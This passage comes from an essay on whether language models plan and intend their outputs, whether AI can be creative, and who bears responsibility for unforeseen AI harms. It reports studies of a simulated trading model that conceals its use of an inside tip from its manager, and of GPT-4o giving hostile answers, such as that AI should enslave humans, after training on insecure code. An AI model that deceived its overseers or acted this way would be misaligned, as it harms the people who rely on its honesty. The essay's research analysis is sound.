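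They tested the Qwen-3 family of models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". The largest model they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the patterns for the planned word made the larger models worse at choosing the right article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) likewise found that the following word can be predicted from a model's internal state when it chooses between "a" and "an". The correct word was among the top five predictions about 90 percent of the time.

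Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. When they changed the rhyme patterns at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the rest of the new line did not make that rhyme easier to reach. The model usually began its second line with little planning and drew on the first line's ending near the end of its own. They conclude that models acquire planning one task at a time.

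Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more confident. They studied 23 openly downloadable models and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present from one billion parameters upwards. They steered each model by adding the average difference between its activations for two rhyme sounds. Steering towards words like "light" changed one model's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word and asked the models to complete what was left. The models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words did lead towards that rhyme.

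Part of the disagreement is about where the researchers intervened. Steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, the word the model has to rhyme with. Altering the model's representation of that word may be more like changing the rhyme it has to match than changing a plan. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because it has no word to rhyme with.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information about a coming rhyme that researchers can read at the line break. In the largest models of three families, a simple program could predict the rhyme from the activations there. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. The others still relied on the rhyme word itself.

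Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result on much smaller models. When he added a word's pattern at the line break, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The effect ended after that word, and the rhyme at the end of the line stayed the same.

| Model | Change at the line break | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Adding the pattern for a word | The line ended with that word in 70% of cases |
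| Gemma-3-27B | Activations from another poem | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Activations from another poem | Almost none |
| Models with under 3 billion parameters | Activations from another poem | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent. Jacopin presents his result as a limit on the Claude finding, not a refutation of it, because his models were far smaller and his method of finding patterns might miss a plan. Size does not fully explain the results, though, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger than the Gemma model. Two models can write equally good rhymes even when only one plans the ending in advance, so a reader cannot tell from the poem whether there was a plan.

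Models can also work out how to reach an ending that someone else has chosen. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), researchers asked a model for sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". For lengths under 11 words, nearly all its sentences were exactly the right length.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models plan the topic of a response before writing it. Given an open-ended prompt, models trained to act as assistants largely settled on a topic before their first word, whereas models trained only to predict text did not. When the researchers supplied an opening on another topic, the assistant models became less certain of each next word. G. and Lindsey call the settled topic a "cached intention". But a model that nearly always picks the same topic would also show little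 uncertainty before writing. Many models, for example, use a river or a weaver when asked for a metaphor about time. The later rise in uncertainty is also weak evidence, because the same researchers found that unexpected text generally makes these models less certain.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested what a model's answer depends on when it is asked whether it meant to say something. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, so that the conversation read as if the model had said it. When he asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident.

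Lindsey then inserted a pattern representing bread into the model's activations at a point before the reply. He had obtained the pattern by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. With the pattern in place, the model accepted "bread" as its own word and invented a reason why it had come to mind. In one example, it then called that reason bizarre and backed away from it.

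He repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model called the word unintentional. Inserting the matching concept lowered that rate substantially, but only in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the network. To check whether the inserted pattern just made the model more willing to agree with anything about bread, he also inserted the concept after the word, while the model was reading the question, and found no similar effect. Inserting an unrelated concept did not explain the effect either. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

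The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by checking whether the word matches what it was representing beforehand. This test is sensible because it depends on the model's state before the output, whereas an explanation made up from the conversation alone would not. In ordinary use it should often give the right answer, because a model's earlier state usually helps produce its next word.

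In his experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the conversation himself, both with and without inserting the concept into the model, so the model produced the word in neither case. When he inserted the concept, a matching state was present but had not caused the word. The model's test could not tell apart a state that matches a word and one that caused it, which is the distinction Davidson drew between having a reason and acting on it. Asking Yue's agent whether it had meant to email Shevlin would raise a similar problem, because its notes on Shevlin's paper would make the email look intended even if they had played no part in sending it.

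A model's "yes" is therefore weak evidence of intention, and the reason it gives is even weaker evidence. Lindsey warns that the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised, and that inserting concepts creates a situation that doesn't occur in normal use.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. When he inserted a concept at the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed it and named it correctly about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials where he inserted nothing, the models in public use never reported an inserted thought.

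*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats this experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and finds that noticing an insertion and identifying it are separate abilities. The table gives each model's rate at the layer where it did best.

| Model | Reported an insertion | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
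| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. If it had partial access to the concept, its mistakes should have resembled the inserted concept, but they were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. Correct answers also tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the insertion before the model began to answer, it detected the insertion about as often but named the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and identifies it by other means. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of how people make up explanations for their own behaviour.

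Some of the models' reports of inserted thoughts are doubtful. At one of the settings where the effect looked most genuine, Qwen also said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered "yes" 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a tendency to say "yes" does not explain the whole effect.

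These results do not apply directly to the "bread" experiment, where the model did not have to name anything because the word was already in the conversation. The matching concept also had more effect there than an unrelated one, so the model still showed some sensitivity to content. Lindsey also found that the two tasks depended on different layers, which suggests that models do them in different ways.

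In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that models are looking inward at all. They added a condition that left the activations alone and made the text itself strange. Three open models could not reliably tell the strange text from tampering with their activations, so they may only be noticing that something is odd. The researchers could not test the Claude models, whose activations are not available outside Anthropic. They also argue that no behavioural test can establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires one process that monitors another. A model uses its internal states to label a film review as negative, for example, but nobody would call that introspection.

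Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how models detect an inserted concept and found that identifying it relies on partly different circuitry. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50 percent, so a model's answer also depends on how much training has inclined it to report such things. Singh and colleagues note that this work does not settle whether the signal comes from monitoring or from ordinary anomaly detection.

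Models might have intentions even if they cannot introspect at all. A cat stalking a bird cannot report what it is doing, but few people would conclude that it has no aim. Failures of introspection are a reason to doubt models' reports about their intentions, but the rhyme experiments did not rely on such reports.

### Whose objective it is

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) sets out what researchers would have to show before concluding that a model deceived someone on purpose. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and deny it, although neither flip is meant to mislead anyone.

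Shkolnikov's framework identifies four mistakes researchers may make. They may treat a later report as proof of an earlier decision, or a randomly drawn answer as the one the model favoured. They may assume that a model favours a falsehood because the falsehood misleads, when the model may just be wrong. They may also credit the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov tested each possibility on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

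To test for an earlier decision, he told the models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time. When he later asked what it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten options. The model therefore could not have made a particular choice before the question, even though it then reported one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9 percent. Once a random draw had put a choice into the text, the model stuck to it in about 99 percent of continuations. A random draw can therefore create a commitment that the model did not have before and then keeps.

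For the second mistake, he showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. When a model favoured the true answer, the sampling settings usually excluded the false one, but when they allowed it, sampling still picked the false answer about one time in five.

In the third test, the models' preference for concealment did depend on whether a lie could mislead someone, so it was more than an accident. A fictional trading system had used an inside tip and had to report to its manager, Amy. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not already know about it than when she did. When the question was worded negatively, the difference was much smaller, at 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen.

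The fourth test examined where the strategy came from. Giving the models an explicit plan for concealment raised their preference for it by 48 and 24 points, compared with giving them only a goal and a motive to conceal. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a goal alone will produce such a strategy, though the result does not rule out that models sometimes devise one. Anything the prompt leaves out might still come from training.

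Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. He argues that training and the prompt determine a model's response, and that sampling affects which response appears but does not supply an objective. As far as he knows, no experiment has shown that a deceptive objective was a model's own. His point about sampling seems right, as does Keshet's similar one, and it applies equally to harmless outputs.

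His standard for ownership is harder to defend, because people's aims also have outside origins. Suppose a woman wants to become a doctor because a surgeon saved her brother's life. She did not choose the event that gave her this ambition, but the ambition is still hers, and she studies for years and turns down easier jobs because of it.

Shkolnikov applies the standard less strictly to living things. He allows that even bacteria and Venus flytraps can show agency, because a persistent internal state organises their behaviour and their surroundings do not fully specify that state. A model's parameters also persist, and the prompt does not fully specify them. For example, training on insecure code led GPT-4o to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. Evolution supplied the flytrap's objectives much as training supplies a model's tendencies, so if training counts as an outside origin,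 evolution should too.

His stronger argument is that prompts easily redirect models. One sentence in a prompt can give a model a different goal, whereas nobody could make the woman give up medicine by telling her that she is a plumber. He suggests removing the program that keeps restarting an agent and checking whether the agent still pursues its task. If it stops, the persistence came from the program. If it continues, that alone proves little, because a language model keeps producing text until it generates a token that ends the answer. Researchers would need to see the same aim survive changes of prompt and guide different actions, which is also how we would judge whether the woman's ambition is really hers.

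A model can form a specific aim even when its broader aim comes from a prompt. In the rhyme experiment, the prompt asked for a couplet and the first line mentioned a carrot, but neither mentioned a rabbit. The software always took the most probable token, so the word wasn't chosen at random. The model's own computation selected "rabbit", and the model then wrote the line to end with that word. This aim lasted only until the end of the line.

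## Whether creativity requires intention

Whether a creative output implies intention depends on what creativity is. People often call new and impressive outputs creative, and creative people normally mean to make something, so calling a model's poem creative can seem to imply that the model meant something by it.

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, requires something to be both original and effective, where effective can mean useful, appropriate or otherwise valuable. This excludes a random string of forty letters, which is original but useless, and a copied recipe, which may be useful but isn't original. Boden, who distinguished the kinds of novelty described earlier, adds that a creative idea must be surprising.

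None of these conditions concerns how the idea came about. The psychologist Teresa Amabile, quoted in *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026), accepts that judges of creativity therefore shouldn't need to know where a product came from. By that standard, many AI systems are already creative. The philosopher Lindsay Brainard agrees that AI systems can produce new and valuable things, but in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* she argues that people prize something richer in human creativity.

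### Spilled paint and a creative sunset

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone knocking over a set of paints while walking through a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition of creativity, but the person has not been creative, because the result was pure luck. Gaut also mentions an oyster that makes a beautiful new pearl and a tree that grows an elegant, distinctive canopy. He says the tree isn't acting at all, let alone creatively, since it has no beliefs or desires.

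Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes reach the same conclusion from the way people use the word "creative". They think we would take someone who said "This sunset is creative" to be talking nonsense, because no agent produced the sunset. When people have to justify calling something creative, they tend to describe how someone made it. "Creative" is also a term of praise that makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they do, so it doesn't apply to a snowflake, however unique and intricate.

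In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul present several striking pictures as the work of an up-and-coming artist, then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to keep admiring the pictures but hesitate to call the program creative. The pictures are the same, so any change of mind must come from what readers believe about where the pictures came from.

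These examples suggest that the process matters, but they don't show which part of it matters. The person who knocked over the paints did not intend to make a picture. She also had no goal, showed no skill and could not have done it again. Any of these might explain why she wasn't creative, and people who think AI can be creative disagree about which one does.

### The argument against AI creativity

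Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, describes an argument against AI creativity that she then disputes. Written out, it runs:

1. Only an agent can be creative.
2. An agent must be able to act intentionally.
3. Intentional action requires mental states, such as a desire for some result and beliefs about how to achieve it.
4. AI systems have no such states.
5. So AI systems cannot be creative, however new and valuable their outputs are.

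Many versions also require the agent to be conscious of its aim, which makes the conditions harder to meet.

The claim that AI systems lack the necessary states is open to doubt. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a target output before producing it when it planned the rhyme "rabbit". Even Pearson and his colleagues, who think AI can be creative, write that AI systems seem unable to do this. The experiment did not show that the model desired anything or was conscious, so people who require those things can still accept the fourth premise. Most replies dispute the link between creativity and intention rather than this premise.

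### A goal without beliefs or desires

Helliwell denies that creative agency requires intentional action. In her view, the reasons for including agency in an account of creativity justify only a minimal kind, in which a system directs its behaviour towards a goal. She develops this view in *Can AI Create with Flair?* by testing AI systems against Gaut's theory that creative processes must have "flair", which he defines by excluding four cases.

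| Uncreative case | What is missing | Helliwell's reply for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spilling paint that forms a picture | A relevant purpose | Training shapes the output, so the random input is not pure luck |
| Mechanically trying every combination | Understanding or skill | Some systems learn to make good images, which is a skill |
| Painting by numbers | Judgement in applying the rules | Neural networks find their own rules during training |
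| A chimpanzee painting until someone takes the picture away | The ability to evaluate the work | Some image generators include a network that scores the pictures |

Gaut's example of trying combinations is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one material after another and discovered vulcanisation, which makes rubber more durable. Gaut likewise thought the chess computer Deep Blue played uncreatively, because it searched through vast numbers of positions. Helliwell finds AlphaGo harder to dismiss as uncreative, because what it has learned narrows its search.

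Gaut doubted that computers could understand anything, but Helliwell points out that he sometimes requires either understanding or skill, not both. She argues that someone can have one without the other. For example, a great footballer may be unable to explain what she does, and a coach who understands the game perfectly may play it badly.

Her reply about evaluation is weaker. The scoring network she describes rates whether a picture could pass for a training image, which measures resemblance, not creative merit. It also normally isn't used after training. An agent that rereads its draft of a story and rewrites the dull parts would be a better example.

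Another objection is that an AI system's goals are not its own. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that such systems can pursue goals but depend on the human goals and values built into their design. Brainard similarly argues that ChatGPT can write a sonnet about cheese when asked but cannot freely take up the project. However, a portrait painter can be creative even if her client chose the sitter, the size and the deadline. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan (2026) compares a model that follows a prompt to artists who work for patrons or editors. Creativity therefore doesn't seem to require initiative in choosing the task, even if it requires intention.

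### The tuned guitar

Langland-Hassan questions whether creative works need to be intended. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. This is no accident, even if the person strumming had no sound in mind. Training similarly tunes the millions of parameters in a neural network, so he argues that its outputs are not accidents, even when they are unintended.

Langland-Hassan thinks human artists often create without consciously planning what they make. The songwriter Neil Young says he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking, and starts again when an idea comes out of nowhere. Paul Simon tries not to think about what a song should say. According to Langland-Hassan, genes and past experience have tuned Young to be a distinctive songwriter, and this can show even in songs he did not plan.

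But Young does intend to write a song. He sits down to do it, notices when he has begun to think, and decides to stop. In Anscombe's terms, his action is intentional under the description "writing a song", though perhaps not under the description "writing that line". Defenders of intentional agency can accept this. Gaut holds that nobody can be creative if she knows in advance exactly what she will make and how. Brainard illustrates this principle with two carpenters who each build a beautiful doll's house. One follows a plan from a book exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Only the second is creative, although she could not have foreseen the result.

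Someone tuned the guitar on purpose too, but nobody thinks the guitar is creative. The comparison shows that a result can be neither accidental nor intended, but not that such a result can be creative. Brainard accepts the first point. She writes that her houseplants don't grow towards the window by accident, but they don't do it intentionally either.

The small image generators that Kamb and Ganguli studied are a good example of tuning, since they reliably make new images, apparently without intending any of them. Gaut would say the same of an oyster making a pearl.

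### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues build on the idea of tuning but think it isn't enough, because a machine might produce one fine painting and then break down, or keep producing the same painting. They define creativity as a system's ability, due to its internal organisation, to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and in a way that is goal-directed, not merely random. The person who spilled the paints lacks this ability, so their definition excludes her without mentioning intention.

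On this account, intention still matters as evidence. If a woman announces that she will write a comic song about her landlord and then writes a good one, luck is an unlikely explanation. Pearson and colleagues list other evidence, such as repeated success, unpredictability that stays within limits, a design suited to the task, and responsiveness, as when a model changes its approach after a user complains that its story isn't creative. They think none of these is necessary. If a sealed box kept producing masterpieces but could never communicate an intention, we would still call it creative.

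Repeated success can be very strong evidence of ability rather than luck. Suppose a lucky process makes a good, original picture once in 100 attempts, while an able painter makes one in every two. The painter is 50 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, and 125,000 times as likely to succeed three times in a row. This comparison works only if we see every attempt, rather than mainly the impressive ones, as with Washoe's signs.

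The successes must also differ from each other. A model that nearly always compares time to a river or a weaver can write a good metaphor without being able to keep finding new ones.

Pearson and colleagues also take into account a maker's ability to explain her work afterwards, but models' explanations are unreliable. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 about a poem it had written, GPT-4 replied that it had chosen to rhyme alternate lines, though the poem was in rhyming couplets.

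Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, which might seem to be a problem for an account of creativity based on repetition. Pearson and colleagues answer that writing the book took time, planning and many smaller creative feats, so we can infer that she could have written another.

Gaut's tree is a harder case for Pearson and colleagues. It grows a distinctive canopy every year and adapts to the light, so it seems to have much of the required ability. They accept that natural systems can be creative, and suggest that their creativity is less apparent to us because we see less of how they work. That will sound like a reason to reject the theory to someone who shares Gaut's intuition. Pearson and colleagues answer the argument from praise by separating praise from approval, since we can approve of a system's creative ability without thinking that it deserves credit.

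### How people use the word

Arguments about spilled paint and sunsets rely on intuitions about language, and Pearson and colleagues think the language is changing. They compared how often the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appeared in Google's collection of scanned books and in News on the Web, a 23.5-billion-word database of online newspapers and magazines. In the books, use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. The phrase had also become more common in the news.

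The researchers call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Writers may use the phrase "creative AI" to deny that such a thing exists or to report a debate about it, and even those who use it approvingly may not have thought about it much. Both series end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the period since ChatGPT's release that November.

The phrase "creative AI" would also become more common if people simply wrote more about AI. If mentions of AI rose tenfold and the same share called it creative, the phrase would appear ten times as often. A better measure would be the share of all mentions of AI that describe it as creative. The phrase is ambiguous as well, because it can mean AI for creative work. As Brainard notes, people call a painter's brushes "creative tools" without thinking that the brushes are creative.

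Pearson and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity. The two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This fits equally well with people regarding agency as part of creativity or treating it as evidence of creativity.

Even perfect data on usage might not settle whether creativity requires intention. Astronomers don't revise their theories because people say that the sun rises. But Paul and Stokes's argument about the sunset appeals to usage, so changes in usage weaken it more than they weaken the arguments below.

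### Modelling agency and having it

In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) argues that rules alone do not prevent creativity, since traditional artists have worked creatively within strict rules. The French novelist Georges Perec, for example, wrote a novel without the letter "e". This argument responds to the oldest objection to creative computers, which is that they only follow rules.

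Thomson-Jones argues that rule-bound work can be creative only if an agent does it. Generative AI makes new things and appears to be an agent, but in her view its rules only model certain functions of agency and cannot make the system an agent. She therefore concludes that the objection to the idea that computers can be creative still holds.

Her argument does not depend on how good the outputs are. A weather program produces no rain, however accurately it models a storm. But a program that models addition really adds. The dispute is therefore about whether agency is more like rain or more like addition. Functionalists would say addition, while Keshet would say rain, because she thinks an aim has to mean something to the system itself.

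### Responsibility and curiosity

Brainard's case for agency, which does not depend on rules, is that people prize creative achievements only when someone is responsible for them in more than a causal sense. On Gary Watson's account, one of two she considers, people are responsible for an action in this sense if it shows what they stand for. A scientist's clever hypothesis, for instance, shows her commitment to understanding nature. But when ChatGPT wrote Brainard a funny sonnet in praise of cheese, the poem did not show that ChatGPT loved cheese or had a sense of humour.

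On Susan Wolf's more demanding account, a maker deserves praise only if she can perceive and appreciate the world much as we do. Wolf's example is the painter El Greco, known for his elongated figures. If an eye condition had prevented him from seeing them as elongated, she thinks we should judge him differently, even though he painted the figures intentionally. ChatGPT cannot taste cheese, so on this view it deserves no praise for what it writes about cheese.

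People also write well about things they don't care for, so the sonnet example isn't decisive. A copywriter who hates cheese could still invent a brilliant advertisement for it. Brainard could reply that the advertisement shows the copywriter's commitment to her craft, and that ChatGPT has no such commitment either.

Brainard proposes that creativity requires curiosity. She argues that a creative process always yields something of epistemic value, such as knowledge or understanding, and that a creative person is partly motivated by the wish to gain it. The carpenter who works without a plan wants to see what she can build. ChatGPT may learn things, but in Brainard's view learning them does not matter to it. In *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*, De Jaegher (2025) similarly argues that creativity arises from things mattering to a living being, and that AI is not alive and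 has no will to survive.

Brainard wrote in 2023 about ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. Part of her evidence was that ChatGPT responded that it had no preferences when given a chance to show curiosity. This is weak evidence, since companies train chatbots to describe themselves in particular ways. She also wrote that an AI model pursues nothing unless someone has told it to. Szeider's later experiment makes this less clear. The prompt told OpenAI's o3 to explore, but the model chose its own project, on ants and algorithms.

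Brainard borrows a test from the philosopher Lani Watson, in which someone who turns down readily available information about a subject is probably not curious about it. Researchers could try this on agents by giving them an unrelated task, without mentioning exploration, and leaving an interesting document where they could easily read it. If an agent regularly read such documents and used them later, it would be behaving as a curious person does. *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* describes curiosity as a state of seeking novelty, and such an agent might meet that definition. Brainard and De Jaegher would not consider the agent curious unless the information also mattered to it.

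Human creativity may not always need curiosity either. A designer who comes up with a clever logo just before a deadline may be motivated only by wanting to finish and go home. *Creative products and creative processes* similarly questions whether human creativity always depends on consciousness, agency, autonomy or awareness of one's own thinking.

### A stalemate over consciousness

Disputes about agency often turn into disputes about consciousness. Someone who thinks AI can be creative may say that an agent needs only goals, while an opponent replies that real agency requires consciousness. In *Does artificial creativity require artificial consciousness?* (2026), which Pearson and colleagues quote, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland points out that the first person can deny this without weakening their own position. He calls the result a "dialectical stalemate". Showing that a system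 plans, revises its work or overcomes obstacles will not end the stalemate, because the opponent can accept this and still ask whether the system is conscious.

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that we cannot currently determine from scientific evidence whether an AI could be conscious, so the only justifiable position is agnosticism. If he is right and creativity requires consciousness, we also don't know whether AI systems can be creative.

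Pearson and colleagues try to avoid the stalemate by explaining, without requiring intentional agency, why accidents aren't creative. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* instead evaluates outputs and process separately. It argues that agents built on language models are creative when judged by their outputs, though not at the most sophisticated level, but still lack key aspects of creativity when judged by the process that produces them.

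### From "creative" to "intended"

The novelty and value of a model's proof don't show that the model intended anything, even if creativity requires intention. Under the standard definition, novelty and value are enough to make the proof creative, but they imply nothing about intention. Under a definition that includes intention, calling the proof creative requires separate evidence that the model intended something, and that evidence makes the argument from creativity unnecessary. Arguing that the proof is creative because it is new and valuable, and intended because it is creative, switches from the first definition to the second.

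After Move 37, Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo was surely creative. He was right if he meant that it had found an original and effective move, but creativity in that sense does not imply anything about the program's intentions. The move alone could not have shown that AlphaGo had acted as a creative person does, if that was what he meant.

Treating creativity as an ability still does not justify inferring intention from it. Succeeding at something one intended is good evidence of creative ability, but the ability may be poor evidence of intention, just as being able to take a pulse is poor evidence of a medical degree. In people, creative ability and intention go together so often that a fine poem is a good sign that someone meant to write one. Nobody has shown that they go together in AI systems, and in small image generators they apparently do not.

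## Who is responsible for an output nobody foresaw

When an AI output that nobody intended does harm, people want to know who is responsible. The word "responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Suppose a supplier mislabels a jar of sauce that contains peanuts, a waiter serves the sauce to a guest, and she has an allergic reaction. The waiter is causally responsible, since he helped to bring the reaction about. He is not morally responsible, because he couldn't have known about the peanuts and it would be unfair to blame him. The supplier may deserve blame for carelessness. Legally, the restaurant might owe the guest compensation even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

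An AI system can clearly cause harm. It is less clear whether anyone is morally responsible for harm that no person expected.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

People normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

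Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

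Written out, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she has enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So they do not have enough control over what it does.
4. So they are not responsible for the harm it causes.
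5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. So nobody is.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is much weaker for legal responsibility, since the law can hold a restaurant liable for harm from a sauce its staff had no reason to suspect. The argument also fits language models less well than systems that change during use, such as the elevator that learns as it works or an agent that rewrites its own instructions. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so its developer can test the same model that the public will use.

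The weakest step is inferring a lack of control from unpredictability, because a person who cannot predict a particular event may still control how likely such events are.

### Once in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in one conversation out of 100,000. Nobody can say which conversation it will be, and a user who receives the advice has met something very improbable. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, however, the expected number of dangerous answers is

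$$np = 10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100$$

If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so almost every month will have between 70 and 130 such answers. The chance of a month with none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The developer cannot foresee any one of these answers but can be practically certain there will be dozens.

Matthias dismisses statistical predictions in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not help to decide who is responsible. But responsibility does not depend on a guarantee. If a brewery knows that one bottle in 100,000 will burst, not knowing which one does not excuse selling the bottles without a warning or stronger glass. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise an elevator's dangers, though he treats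 this as a separate point.

Whether the developer deserves blame depends on what it could have done to prevent dangerous answers, as well as on their rate. Suppose these answers cause an average of $20,000 of harm each, or $2 million a month in total. A filter that costs $300,000 a month and stops 80 percent of them would prevent $1.6 million of harm, so a developer that refused to pay for it would be careless. If the only available filter also blocked most of the chatbot's good medical advice, refusing to use it might be reasonable. Another of Matthias's examples involves a similar tradeoff. The designers of a program that diagnoses lung cancer accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. They are responsible for that decision, but it may have been the right one.

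A developer also has to find out how often dangerous answers occur. In 10,000 test conversations, an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 9.5 percent chance of appearing. It takes about 300,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. If 10,000 tests turn up no dangerous answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a month if the system handled 10 million conversations in that time. The absence of a dangerous answer in testing is therefore a good excuse only if the developer ran enough tests of the right kind.

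### Dogs, and harms that are new in kind

Similarly, a man whose dog snaps at cyclists does not know when it will bite, but he is to blame if he lets it run loose beside a cycle path and it bites one. In some places, an owner is legally liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous, and in others he is liable regardless. Neither rule requires a court to decide what the dog intended. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, notes that owners of farm animals often have to pay for the damage their animals do, whatever anyone intended, and proposes extending this strict liability to whoever deploys an AI system.

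The comparison is limited because everyone knows that dogs bite, whereas some harms from AI are new in kind, and nobody can estimate the rate of a harm that no one has thought of. The hostile answers that GPT-4o gave after training on insecure code surprised even specialists. A company that had given a model similar training a few years earlier, for some innocent reason, would have had no incident to learn from.

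How new a harm is depends on how people describe it, just as an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. It was very hard to foresee that a model trained on insecure code would say that AI should enslave humans. It was much easier to foresee that further training might change the model's behaviour on unrelated questions, and that possibility alone would have justified testing the model again before release. The description "something may go wrong" is too vague to be useful because it makes every harm foreseeable. A sensible rule is to describe the harm in just enough detail to show which precautions would have prevented it.

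In American negligence law, a defendant is usually liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. AI developers may argue that they could not have foreseen an injury because the particular chain of events that led to it was new, complex or obscure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* holds that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place.

Some harms will still be new under every useful description, and no reasonable precaution would have prevented them. Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for these, but that need not mean there is a responsibility gap. When a sandstorm and a slow radio link cause a technician on Earth to steer a Mars rover into a hole, Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* notes that several philosophers have asked whether the supposed gaps are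 simply accidents too. To show that there is a gap, one would have to show that somebody ought to be to blame and yet nobody is. Developers also can't use the excuse for long, because once the first case is public, they can look for the next one.

### Many hands

Even when a precaution was available, it can be hard to find the person who should have taken it. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein argued in 2025 that language models worsen this old problem of "many hands" in organisations, because many agents at many levels interact to produce a result. Llorca Albareda goes further in *Uncovering the Gap*, arguing that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups.

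Groups can make decisions that none of their members would have made. Suppose a company will release a model only if its testing, filter and monitoring are all adequate, and three managers vote on each separately.

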